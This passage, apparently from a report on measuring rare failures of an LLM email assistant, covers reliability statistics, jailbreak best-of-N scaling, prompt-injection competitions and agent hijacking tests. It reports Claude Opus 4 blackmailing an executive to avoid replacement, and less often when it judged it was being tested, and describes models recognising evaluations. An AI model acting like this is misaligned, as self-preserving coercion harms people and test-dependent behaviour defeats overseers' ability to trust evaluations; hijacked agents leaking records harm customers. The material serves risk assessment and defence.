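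Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed for self-driving cars, the assessor states only a goal ε and a belief θ, the probability before testing that the failure rate is no higher than ε. Very many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one among them that gives the lowest confidence after testing, and reports that figure. To support a claim that the rate is below p after n clean runs, the worst prior places all the belief in success exactly at ε and all the remaining belief just above p, where a failing system is hardest to detect. The confidence in the claim is then at least

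θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The numerator is the probability that the system meets its goal and passes every test. The denominator is the numerator plus the probability that the system fails to meet the claim but still passes every test. The table applies the formula to two claims about the assistant, each paired with a goal ten times stricter than the claim.

| Belief before testing that the goal is met | Clean runs to claim under 1% | Clean runs to claim under 1 in 10,000 |
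|---|---|---|
| 10% | 569 | 57,000 |
| 50% | 326 | 33,000 |
| 90% | 83 | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary 95% bound, with no prior | 299 | 30,000 |

An optimistic team needs about a seventh as many runs as a sceptical one, and a team that is already 95% sure needs none. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. The ordinary method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show that a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver. Someone who is 90% confident beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer needs 69 million miles, while someone who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. With the conservative method, no number of clean runs will support a claim stricter than the goal ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes how to get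 past this limit. As an assessor specifies more of the prior, the conservative result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation.

The main question is whether anything supports a belief of 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that support could come from a simple safety mechanism that does not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. The assistant has one such mechanism, the recipient list, but the list cannot stop it from sending one customer's records to another. The builder's track record could also provide support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, someone who began with no view should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, a team would need eight earlier assistants that all met the goal. It would also need evidence that each one did,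 and some reason to think the new assistant resembles them. Littlewood and Strigini add that software engineers have no convincing measure of such resemblance.

I would therefore use the method more to show the belief behind a rating than to reduce the number of tests. If the assessor states a starting belief of 90% and explains why, a sceptical manager can redo the calculation with 50%. For a new agent with no comparable predecessors, the ordinary bound is easier to defend.

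### Repeated prompts count for less than they seem to

All the figures so far are valid only if the runs are independent. In agent tests they often aren't, because writing realistic test emails takes effort and rerunning them takes little. For example, the 300 clean runs could have come from 30 emails run ten times each.

Survey statisticians correct for such repetition by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per email and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between emails. No published figure for ρ covers disclosures by email assistants. This illustration uses 0.78, based on the variance that Sediqin and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on long professional tasks rather than email. With 10 runs per email, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.78, or about 8. The 300 runs are then equivalent to about 37 independent ones, and the upper bound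 rises from 1% to about 8%. Even a thousand runs per email would raise the effective number only to 38.

The team can avoid borrowing a number by counting each email once. With 30 clean emails, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. This holds however similar the runs of one email are, as long as the emails are a random sample. The same rule should apply to emails that a language model has generated from a few templates, because 300 variations on six templates may provide little more evidence than six tests.

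Serious doubts about whether tests are independent can make testing useless. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines an assessor who cannot rule out that one result influences the next. When the other evidence is weak, a conservative assessor's confidence eventually falls as clean runs accumulate, because strongly dependent tests tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case described in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), a system that misses its target would still be likely to produce a clean series, so a long series stops distinguishing good systems from ones that are slightly too unreliable. Drawing each test email separately and restoring the assistant's memory and databases between runs gives the assessor a reason to dismiss the possibility of dependence.

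### Two questions that one score can answer

The 1% and 9.5% bounds are both correct. The 1% bound applies to the assistant's failure rate on those 30 emails, and the 9.5% bound applies to its failure rate on all the emails from which the team drew the 30. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) makes this distinction for benchmarks. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all the similar questions that the set might have contained. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) had already treated test questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population.

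Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. Estimates of generalized accuracy had wider margins of error than estimates of accuracy on the fixed questions, because they also have to allow for chance in which questions the benchmark contained. Some pairs of models differed clearly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, describes a group of models that averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. Despite the similar averages, the models were more consistent when they repeated a table question than a logic question, and their results varied more from one table question to another. By the argument above, repeated runs of the same table question would add less information than repeated runs of the same logic question.

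Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates both kinds of variation and can narrow the margins but requires extra assumptions. It helps less when no run has failed, because the data then contain no differences between emails for the model to estimate, and any figure it produces will come from its assumptions. Counting emails is cruder but still works in that case.

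NIST has also drafted guidance, AI 800-2, on choosing benchmarks, running such tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the draft says evaluators should account for two sources of variation, the randomness of a model's answers and the choice of test items. It also advises them to consider publishing results for each item as well as totals, to qualify their claims, and to recognise that the statistics may not capture effects such as the format of a prompt or the state of the test environment. For the assistant, reporting only "300 runs, no failures" would fall short of this advice, because a reader would also need to know that there were 30 emails with ten runs each, and whether the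 stated bound covers only those emails.

The NIST guidance does not appear to be final. In July 2026, best-practice guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, still linked to the initial public draft. The NAAIMES document does not cover agent evaluations, because they raise further questions about reliability, the software around the model and the set-up of the test environment. For those, it refers readers to the NIST draft and other documents.

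### Failures that the grader misses

A person or a model has to judge whether each run ended in a disclosure. If the grader misses a fifth of the real disclosures, an assistant with a failure rate of p will appear to fail at a rate of only 0.8p. The clean series shows that the apparent rate is below 1%, so the true rate could be as high as 1.25% (1%/0.8). If the grader misses half of the disclosures, the bound doubles to 2%.

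This correction is small beside the effect of repeated emails, but it depends on knowing how often the grader misses a disclosure. The team can estimate this by planting known disclosures among the transcripts. If the grader catches all of twenty planted cases, the team can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 86% of such cases. The corrected bound is then about 1.15%. The team can claim only 90% confidence in that figure, because it combines two bounds that could each be wrong 5% of the time.

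A more serious problem arises if the grader resembles the control it is checking. Suppose the same language model reviews the assistant's outgoing mail and grades the tests. The grader then receives only the disclosures that the reviewer let through, which are the kind this model tends to miss. It might catch 80% of disclosures in general but hardly any of these. The planted cases should therefore include disclosures that got past the reviewer.

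False alarms do less harm to a clean series than missed failures, since they make the assistant look worse and somebody will usually investigate them. But they do distort other measurements. The Princeton *Comment* reports wrong answer keys in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, which made agents look overconfident when they had solved the task. When only verified tasks were kept, the agents' scores for predicting their own failures improved in almost every case.

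For this failure, the team usually does not need a judging model. It can fill the test database with invented customers, give each record a unique code, and have a simple program search every outgoing message and attachment for codes that the recipient should not receive. The program does not share the reviewer's weaknesses, but it will miss a record that the assistant has paraphrased without its code, so people still need to read some of the output.

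### Tests that differ from use

Even with a perfect grader and 30,000 independent emails, the bound would apply only to emails like those in the test. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) expresses residual risk as an average over possible scenarios. Each scenario counts as 1 if the system fails in it and 0 if it does not, weighted by how often it occurs in real operation. A simulated test instead weights scenarios by how often they occur in the simulation. The paper, which is about robots and vehicles, warns that this difference can lead testers to underestimate the risk.

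Suppose 2% of real emails contain scanned attachments, and the assistant sends the wrong customer's records in 5% of those cases. Scans alone will cause ten disclosures a month. If the test archive has lost its attachments, the assistant could still complete 3 million clean runs. The calculated bound would fall with each run, while the true rate stayed at no less than 1 in 1,000 emails.

When the team knows about such a category, it can test that category separately. If 150 emails with scans produce no failures, the bound for that category is 2%, or about four disclosures a month across all tasks. Getting the same assurance from randomly chosen emails would take about 7,500 runs. The harder cases are the categories nobody has thought of, including messages from attackers who change their methods in response to the controls. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that even for ordinary software,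 engineers had no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment into a figure for another.

Language models can sometimes recognise a test, which is a difficulty older software did not pose. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly pick out the evaluation about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of outside experts, noted that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from deployment.

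Recognising a test matters only if models behave differently when they recognise one, and there is some evidence that they do. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 controlled a fictional company's email. The model was threatened with replacement, had material it could use to blackmail the executive responsible, and was asked to consider whether it was being evaluated. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so the gap does not prove that recognising the test caused the restraint. The scenario was also far from ordinary office work.

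These results probably have little bearing on accidental errors, such as attaching the wrong file, since those do not depend on whether the model recognises a test. They are more relevant to planted instructions. A crude test message addressed to "Test Customer 1" may make the assistant more cautious than a convincing message from a real supplier would. If so, the series without failures measures the failure rate of a more careful assistant than the one that will handle the company's mail, and more runs of the same kind will not reveal the difference. Real archived emails, realistic invented records and the same tools and permissions as in daily use would make the test harder to recognise. They would also bring it closer to operating conditions in other respects, which makes them a better use of money than extending an artificial test from 30,000 runs to 300,000.

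## From single runs to a year of use: repeated attempts and rare failures

Tests measure failures per run, but a likelihood rating covers a period of use. If each of m runs fails with probability p, independently of the others, the likelihood of at least one failure is one minus the chance that none fails:

1 − (1 − p)^m

For small p, this is very close to 1 − e^(−mp), where mp is the expected number of failures. The table applies the formula to the email assistant, which handles 10,000 tasks a month.

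| Failure rate per task | Expected disclosures a year | Likelihood in a month | Likelihood in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12,000 | 10 | 57% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 120,000 | 1 | 8% | 63% |
| 1 in 1.2 million | 0.1 | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 12 million | 0.01 | 0.08% | 1% |

The expected number of harmful outputs is close to the likelihood of at least one only when both are small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) confuse the two in a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Their example is a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and they put the chance of a harmful output on a given day at about 1. The model would average one harmful output a day, but 37% of days would have none.

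An upper bound on the failure rate converts to an upper bound on the yearly likelihood in the same way, with the same confidence level. The 1% bound from 300 clean runs becomes a yearly bound of practically 100%. To claim that the likelihood is at most 10% a year, the owner needs to show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1.14 million, which takes about 3.4 million clean runs.

The conversion needs more care when the owner is unsure of the rate. Operator B in the earlier example saw a 10% chance of a flaw in the controls. If that flaw caused ten disclosures a year instead of one, the expected number would be one a year, and the formula would give a likelihood of 63%. The actual likelihood would be about 10%, because almost all the expected disclosures come from the 10% chance that the controls are flawed.

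### One input tried many times

Differences between inputs have the same effect. Suppose planted instructions work against the assistant in 1% of attempts on average, and an attacker picks one instruction at random and sends it 100 times. If every instruction has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If 1% of instructions always work and the rest never do, the chance stays at 1%, because the other 99 attempts only repeat the first result. The third column of the table shows a case in between, where about half the instructions work less than once in 1,000 attempts and a few work often.

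| Attempts with one instruction | Every instruction works 1% of the time | Success rates vary, averaging 1% | 1% of instructions always work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 30% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 55% | 1% |

The expected number of successes in 100 attempts is one in all three cases. In the last case, though, that average comes from a 1% chance of 100 disclosures, so the event is less likely but its impact is much greater.

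If the attacker instead picks a new instruction at random for every attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63% in all three cases. The average rate is therefore enough for accidental disclosures if the assistant's emails mostly differ from one another and the team has averaged over the right mix of them. It is not enough when an attacker keeps resending one message, or when the assistant sends a report to the same customers every Monday.

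### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

To predict the effect of repeated attempts, a team needs to know how much success rates vary between inputs. SABER, a method from the University of Rochester and Microsoft Research, estimates this variation from a modest number of attempts on each input. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* to estimate the risk from attackers who try to make a model comply with a harmful request and need only one of N attempts to work.

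SABER gives each request its own success probability θ and assumes that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution. This distribution covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β, with a mean of α/(α + β). When α is well below 1, many requests have success probabilities close to zero. The third column of the table above uses α = 0.2 and β = 19.8.

A request with success probability θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives SABER's scaling law. For large N, the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds at least once is approximately

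1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the term in square brackets is a constant. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore multiplies the share of surviving requests by 10^(−α). Under this formula, risk grows slowly when α is small, although Feng and colleagues write at one point that it grows quickly.

The version of SABER that usually performed best uses S, the share of requests broken after n attempts, and takes only α from the fitted distribution. Its prediction for the share broken after N attempts is 1 − (1 − S)(n/N)^α. In one experiment, the attacker randomly scrambled and capitalised the words of requests to GPT-4.1-mini, and the fitted α was 0.37. If such an attack has broken 75% of requests after 100 attempts, then 25% × (100/1,000)^0.37, or about 11%, should remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts.

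*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why progress is this slow. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across requests falls only as a power of that number, because the easy requests succeed early and leave the hard ones. The power law holds only if enough requests have very low success rates. For one model, Llama 3 8B, too few did, and its results did not follow the power law.

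Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, using 12 combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. For each combination, they ran 10,000 attempts per request to find the true result. They then used SABER to predict, from only 100 attempts per request, the share of requests broken after 1,000 attempts. The 12 prediction errors in their results table average 1.66 percentage points, and the largest is 6.05. Their abstract gives the same average, but their introduction incorrectly gives 1.25.

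The baseline method treated each request's observed success rate as exact, and its average error was 12.04 points. It assumed that a request with no successes in 100 attempts would never succeed. But a request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance of producing at least one in 1,000.

For a risk rating, the direction of SABER's errors matters more than their size. SABER underestimated success in nine of the 12 combinations and overestimated it in two. The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in only nine of the 12, though the predictions were still fairly accurate in the other three. The experiment extrapolated by a factor of ten. Beyond that, the result depends on whether some requests can never succeed. A Beta distribution rules this out, so SABER's basic formula predicts that every request eventually succeeds. Feng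 and colleagues offer a variant in which a share of requests never succeed, but 100 attempts are too few to reliably distinguish a success rate of zero from one of 1 in 10,000.

The team could use the same method to test the assistant against planted instructions. It would choose a varied set of instructions, run each several times and record how often a disclosure follows. In Feng and colleagues' simulation with a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, making about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests gave the most precise estimate of α. The fitted numbers would apply only to the set of instructions tested, and an attacker who changes method could have a different success rate.

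In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) estimate, without assuming a Beta distribution, how many responses to a given prompt the model should at least produce before an unsafe one appears. Their method guarantees a limit on how often this estimate will be too high.

### Tasks with several steps

Many harmful outcomes require more than one step. A planted email leads to a disclosure only if the classifier passes it, the agent looks up the records, the agent writes to an address on the permitted list, and the reviewer lets the message through. A team can test each step separately by starting the agent from a prepared state, for example by giving the reviewer a harmful draft that a tester wrote.

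Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out what such tests imply if no step ever succeeds. Their answer depends on whether a failed attempt erases the agent's progress. If it does, the agent must pass k steps in a row, and its chance of finishing within B attempts is about B × p^k, where p is the small probability of success at each step. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only k successes in total, and the chance is about (Bp)^k/k!, which grows much faster with B.

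Their worked example uses a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones in a task. The example uses these results to estimate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

If the success rate at every milestone were 8.8%, all 40 tests would fail with probability 0.912^40, or 2.5%. With 2.5% as the cutoff, 8.8% is the highest common rate consistent with the tests. At that rate, the chance of passing four milestones in a row is 0.088^4, about 1 in 16,600. In B attempts, a run of four successes can start at any of B − 3 points, so the total risk is at most (B − 3)/16,600. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues raise the limit to 185 attempts with a computer-assisted proof.

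If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough. At a success rate of 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the same tests support only ten attempts.

An attempt here is one try at one milestone. A complete trial runs from the start until the first failure, and if each failure erases all progress, the limit is 166 complete trials. If the assistant receives 240 planted emails a year and treats each one afresh, 166 trials take about eight months. But an assistant with long-term memory might store part of a planted instruction and act on it later. If all progress carried over, ten attempts would take about two weeks. The owner therefore has to find out what the assistant retains between tasks before using either number.

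Both numbers also depend on an assumption that the tests do not check, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. Under this assumption, the chance of success at each milestone is never higher in real use than in the tests, whatever has happened before, including in earlier attempts.

The assumption greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. To show with complete trials alone that fewer than 1 in 16,600 succeed, a team would need about 61,000 trials without a success. Testing by milestones took 40 short tests. This reduction comes from multiplying the four rates, which is wrong if success at one milestone makes success at the next more likely. Suppose some hidden condition makes every step succeed on 8.8% of occasions and fail on the rest. Forty tests on separate occasions would still have a 2.5% chance of showing no success, but a complete trial would succeed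 8.8% of the time.

For the assistant, a planted email convincing enough to get past the classifier may also be more likely to persuade the agent. The reviewer may treat the agent's fluent draft differently from a tester's crude one. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues mention other ways the assumption can fail, such as an agent improving between attempts. Their model also excludes routes that skip a milestone. They cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues in which milestone-based estimates could understate how often agents completed whole tasks. A sample of complete trials would be a useful check, even if it is far too small to establish the final rate.

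### Making a rare failure common enough to count

When a failure happens once in 10,000 responses, most samples of 500 contain none. Importance sampling addresses this by drawing responses from a model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference between the two models. Angell and colleagues apply it to language models by making an unsafe version of the model they want to measure.

Angell and colleagues first compare the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, on safe and unsafe examples. They add the average difference to the activations during generation, which pushes the model towards harmful responses. They then adjust the strength of this push, mix in the original model's probabilities and sometimes switch to the original model after the first few words. These adjustments keep the unsafe version close enough to the original for the correction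 to work.

Each harmful response x then gets a weight of p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the original model and q(x) is its probability under the unsafe one. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful responses 10% of the time, and each is 1,000 times as likely as under the original. Of 500 responses from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful response.

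Angell and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, using 10,000 ordinary samples per question as the reference. Their estimates generally matched the reference with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and 500 samples were enough for rates around 1 in 10,000. But at that rate the reference contains only about one harmful response per question, and the comparison leaves out questions where it contains none, so the evidence is stronger for rates around 1 in 1,000.

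Another group, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), has since tested the method under harder conditions in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They used about 1,000 samples for each of three kinds of harmful request to a Llama model, with true rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. The method's average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. Errors of this size would seldom move a rating by more than one level on NIST's frequency scale, where most levels span a factor of ten.

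Wording makes a much larger difference. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the questions without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated rate of harmful answers from the model Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. An accurate rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about a year of differently worded messages, so the team still has to sample many inputs.

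The unsafe version may also fail in different ways from the original, which is harder to notice. Suppose the original assistant sometimes attaches the wrong file and sometimes pastes the wrong customer's details into a message, but the unsafe version makes only the first mistake. The calculation will then miss the second mistake and give too low a rate, and the samples will show no sign of the problem. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the weights seen in a sample cannot certify that it covers failures nobody has observed.

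Yang and colleagues change the model's weights instead of its activations. They can start without examples of the failure if they have a related signal to increase, such as the probability of a delete command when the event is a successful deletion. On two small models, they estimated the rates of events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on the smaller model, 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate on average. They used mostly artificial events because they could verify the true rates independently.

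For failures this rare, the choice of method can also depend on whether it would be worse to overestimate or underestimate the rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on small models for rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The method that was most accurate when both errors were penalized equally did worse than one that tended to overestimate once underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Methods that searched for inputs causing the failure often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which an owner could easily mistake for evidence that the risk is low.

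### Forecasting from the worst inputs in a test

Importance sampling measures the failure rate for one input. A year of use contains many inputs, and a few of the worst may account for most of the risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme-value theory to predict the failure rates of those worst inputs. Engineers use the same theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

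For each test query i, Jones and colleagues measure p_i, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query once. The likelihood of at least one failure over n different queries is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

This is the formula from the start of the section, with a separate rate for each input. The forecast of the largest values of p_i in a bigger set extends a straight line fitted through the ten highest in the test, on a plot of −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the number of queries. If the relationship stays linear, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor.

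Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has a failure rate of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its size. If the pattern holds, the next two tenfold increases should shrink it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the worst query in 100,000 should fail about once in 60 attempts, far more often than any query in the test set.

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and estimated how likely four Claude models were to reply with a particular harmful sentence. Their forecasts of the worst query's failure rate were within a factor of ten of the actual rate 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a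 log-normal distribution to all the queries. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by much more than a factor of ten.

A likelihood rating requires the combined risk over all queries rather than the worst query's rate. Forecasts of this combined risk that extrapolated from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000 were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average. If a forecast of one disclosure a year could be that wrong in either direction, the true figure might be anywhere from 0.05 to 20 a year. That range overlaps every level of NIST's frequency scale except the highest.

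The forecasts assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their own estimates and found that results on 30% of 7,725 rephrased questions predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. But they split the questions at random, so versions of the same question would usually have appeared in both parts, making the parts more alike than last year's emails and next year's will be.

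p_i is also hard to measure for failures as rare as the assistant's. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided repeated runs by using the probability that the model assigned to a fixed sentence. An accidental disclosure can take countless forms, so the team would have to run each email many times. At a true rate of 1 in 120,000, running 1,000 emails 100 times each would produce fewer than one disclosure on average, and the method needs ten emails with measurable rates to fit its line. If the team instead ran each of 100,000 different emails once and saw no disclosures, that would put the rate below 1 in 33,000 without any assumption about the worst cases.

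### What a customer can do through an API

Most companies rent a model through an API, an interface that accepts text and returns text. They cannot see the model's weights or activations, so they cannot use most methods for very rare failures.

| Method | What it estimates | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SABER (Feng and colleagues) | Share of inputs that fail within N attempts | Repeated runs |
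| Milestone tests (Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues) | Upper limit on the chance of completing a task within B attempts | Control over the agent's starting state |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Failure rate for one input | Model weights |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Failure rate for one input | Model weights, with the means to train them |
| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Failure rate for one input | Activations, for the more accurate version |
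| Extreme-value forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Growth of risk with the number of inputs | Probabilities of chosen outputs, or many repeated runs |

Weighted Ensemble comes closest to bridging this divide. It draws every response from the original model but pauses at intervals to copy the partial responses that seem likely to end in failure and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a share of the weight of the response it was copied from, so the estimate remains unbiased. Liu and colleagues used activations to guide the copying and reduced the three errors from 31%, 44% and 129% to 14%, 16% and 26%.

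A simpler version scores only the text written so far, so a customer could use it if the API lets them continue a partial response. It did about as well as Angell and colleagues' method on two of the three kinds of request and better on the third. But in a test with a small story-writing model and a failure rate of about 1 in 80,000, it was less efficient than ordinary sampling.

A vendor has the access that its customers lack and could run these calculations for them. It would still have to extend the methods to agents, because Angell and colleagues tested only single-turn answers from models that do not reason at length before answering. In importance sampling, the weight of a response is a product over all its tokens, so small differences between the two models build up as the text gets longer. An assistant's run also includes search results and database records that neither model wrote.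 Until somebody shows that the methods work under those conditions, the owner of a rented assistant can support a rate below 1 in 100,000 only by running about 300,000 different tasks without a failure.

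## Adversarial tests: why attack success rates are not likelihoods

Testers would learn little about prompt injection from even 300,000 ordinary emails, because few, if any, would contain an attack. They therefore write their own attacks and count how many work. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attack succeeds. It estimates how often an attack works once launched against one agent by testers with particular methods and a particular amount of time. The likelihood that the email assistant discloses records during a year also depends on how many attacks arrive and who sends them.

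### What testers count

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a three-week public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 models by planting instructions in emails, web pages, code and other content. Participants saw each response and could adapt their next attempt to it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

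These rates depend on how the organisers counted. Participants could try an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and every try counted as an attempt. Across all models, 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. In most scenarios, a success also required the agent's final answer to conceal what had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but met the concealment criteria in only about half of those cases. For the email assistant, 16% would be the more relevant figure, because sending records to an outsider is a disclosure whether or not the assistant mentions it.

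Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates also average over beginners and failed experiments, so they are not an upper bound for a skilled attacker who has finished developing an attack. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

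### How many attacks arrive

An attack success rate corresponds to what FAIR calls vulnerability, the share of threat events that end in a loss. The test does not measure how often threat events occur, because the testers chose how many attacks to launch. The table gives the likelihood of at least one successful attack in a year at the competition's lowest and highest attack success rates, assuming that every planted email has the same independent chance of success.

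| Planted emails a year | Likelihood at 0.5% per attempt | Likelihood at 8.5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 16% |
| 24 | 11% | 88% |
| 240 | 70% | Almost 100% |

An owner who knows only that 0.5% of attacks succeed cannot work out the likelihood of a successful attack in a given year. It is about 1% for a company that receives two attacks a year and about 70% for one that receives 240. Assuming that an attack will come does not help much, since that is equally true of both companies. The number of attacks has to come from records of real attacks or from somebody's judgement.

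Attack frequency and success rates also tend to rise together. Suppose that in nine years out of ten the assistant receives 24 planted emails, each with a 0.5% chance of success. In the tenth year somebody publishes a working attack, and the assistant receives 2,400 planted emails, each with a 20% chance. The long-run average is 48 disclosures a year, nearly all of them from the bad year. Multiplying the average number of emails (262) by the average yearly success rate (2.45%) gives only 6.4. Yet that figure overstates the likelihood, because it would imply a disclosure almost every year, while the actual chance in any given year is about 20%.

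### A new attack on an unchanged agent

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports an attack success rate that rose sevenfold although the agent stayed the same. CAISI tested agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of four simulated work environments. Each test gave the agent a legitimate task along with data that contained an attack.

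The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using a random part of the tasks in one environment, and tested them on the tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on those held-back tasks, so the increase cannot come from fitting the attack to particular tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

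If CAISI had tried the old attack 1,000 times, a 95% confidence interval around the 11% success rate would run from about 9% to 13%. With 10,000 tries, it would narrow to between 10.4% and 11.6%. Both intervals are far below 81% because they account for chance variation in which tasks came up and how the model responded, but not for attacks that nobody had written yet.

A list of known attacks is not a random sample of what will arrive next year, unlike ordinary emails drawn from the company's archive. Attackers don't choose at random either, because they keep what works and drop what fails. Defences that stop every attack in a fixed test often fail against attackers who can adapt to them.

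Another weakness of the competition's intervals is that they treat attempts as independent, although a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues put the success rate for agents that use tools at 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%, based on tens of thousands of attempts. They found five groups of near-identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and four of the groups each came from a single person. If those four people had not taken part, the rate might well have fallen outside the interval.

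CAISI also tested repeated attempts at five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending an untrusted recipient a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. On average, one attempt succeeded 57% of the time, and 25 attempts succeeded at least once 80% of the time. If every attack had a 57% chance on every attempt, 25 attempts would almost never all fail, so the agent must have resisted some attacks nearly every time. Success rates also varied widely between tasks and were low for stealing a large amount of data. The assistant's owner should therefore use the rate for disclosing records, not an average that includes harmless emails.

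### Attempts, tasks and attackers

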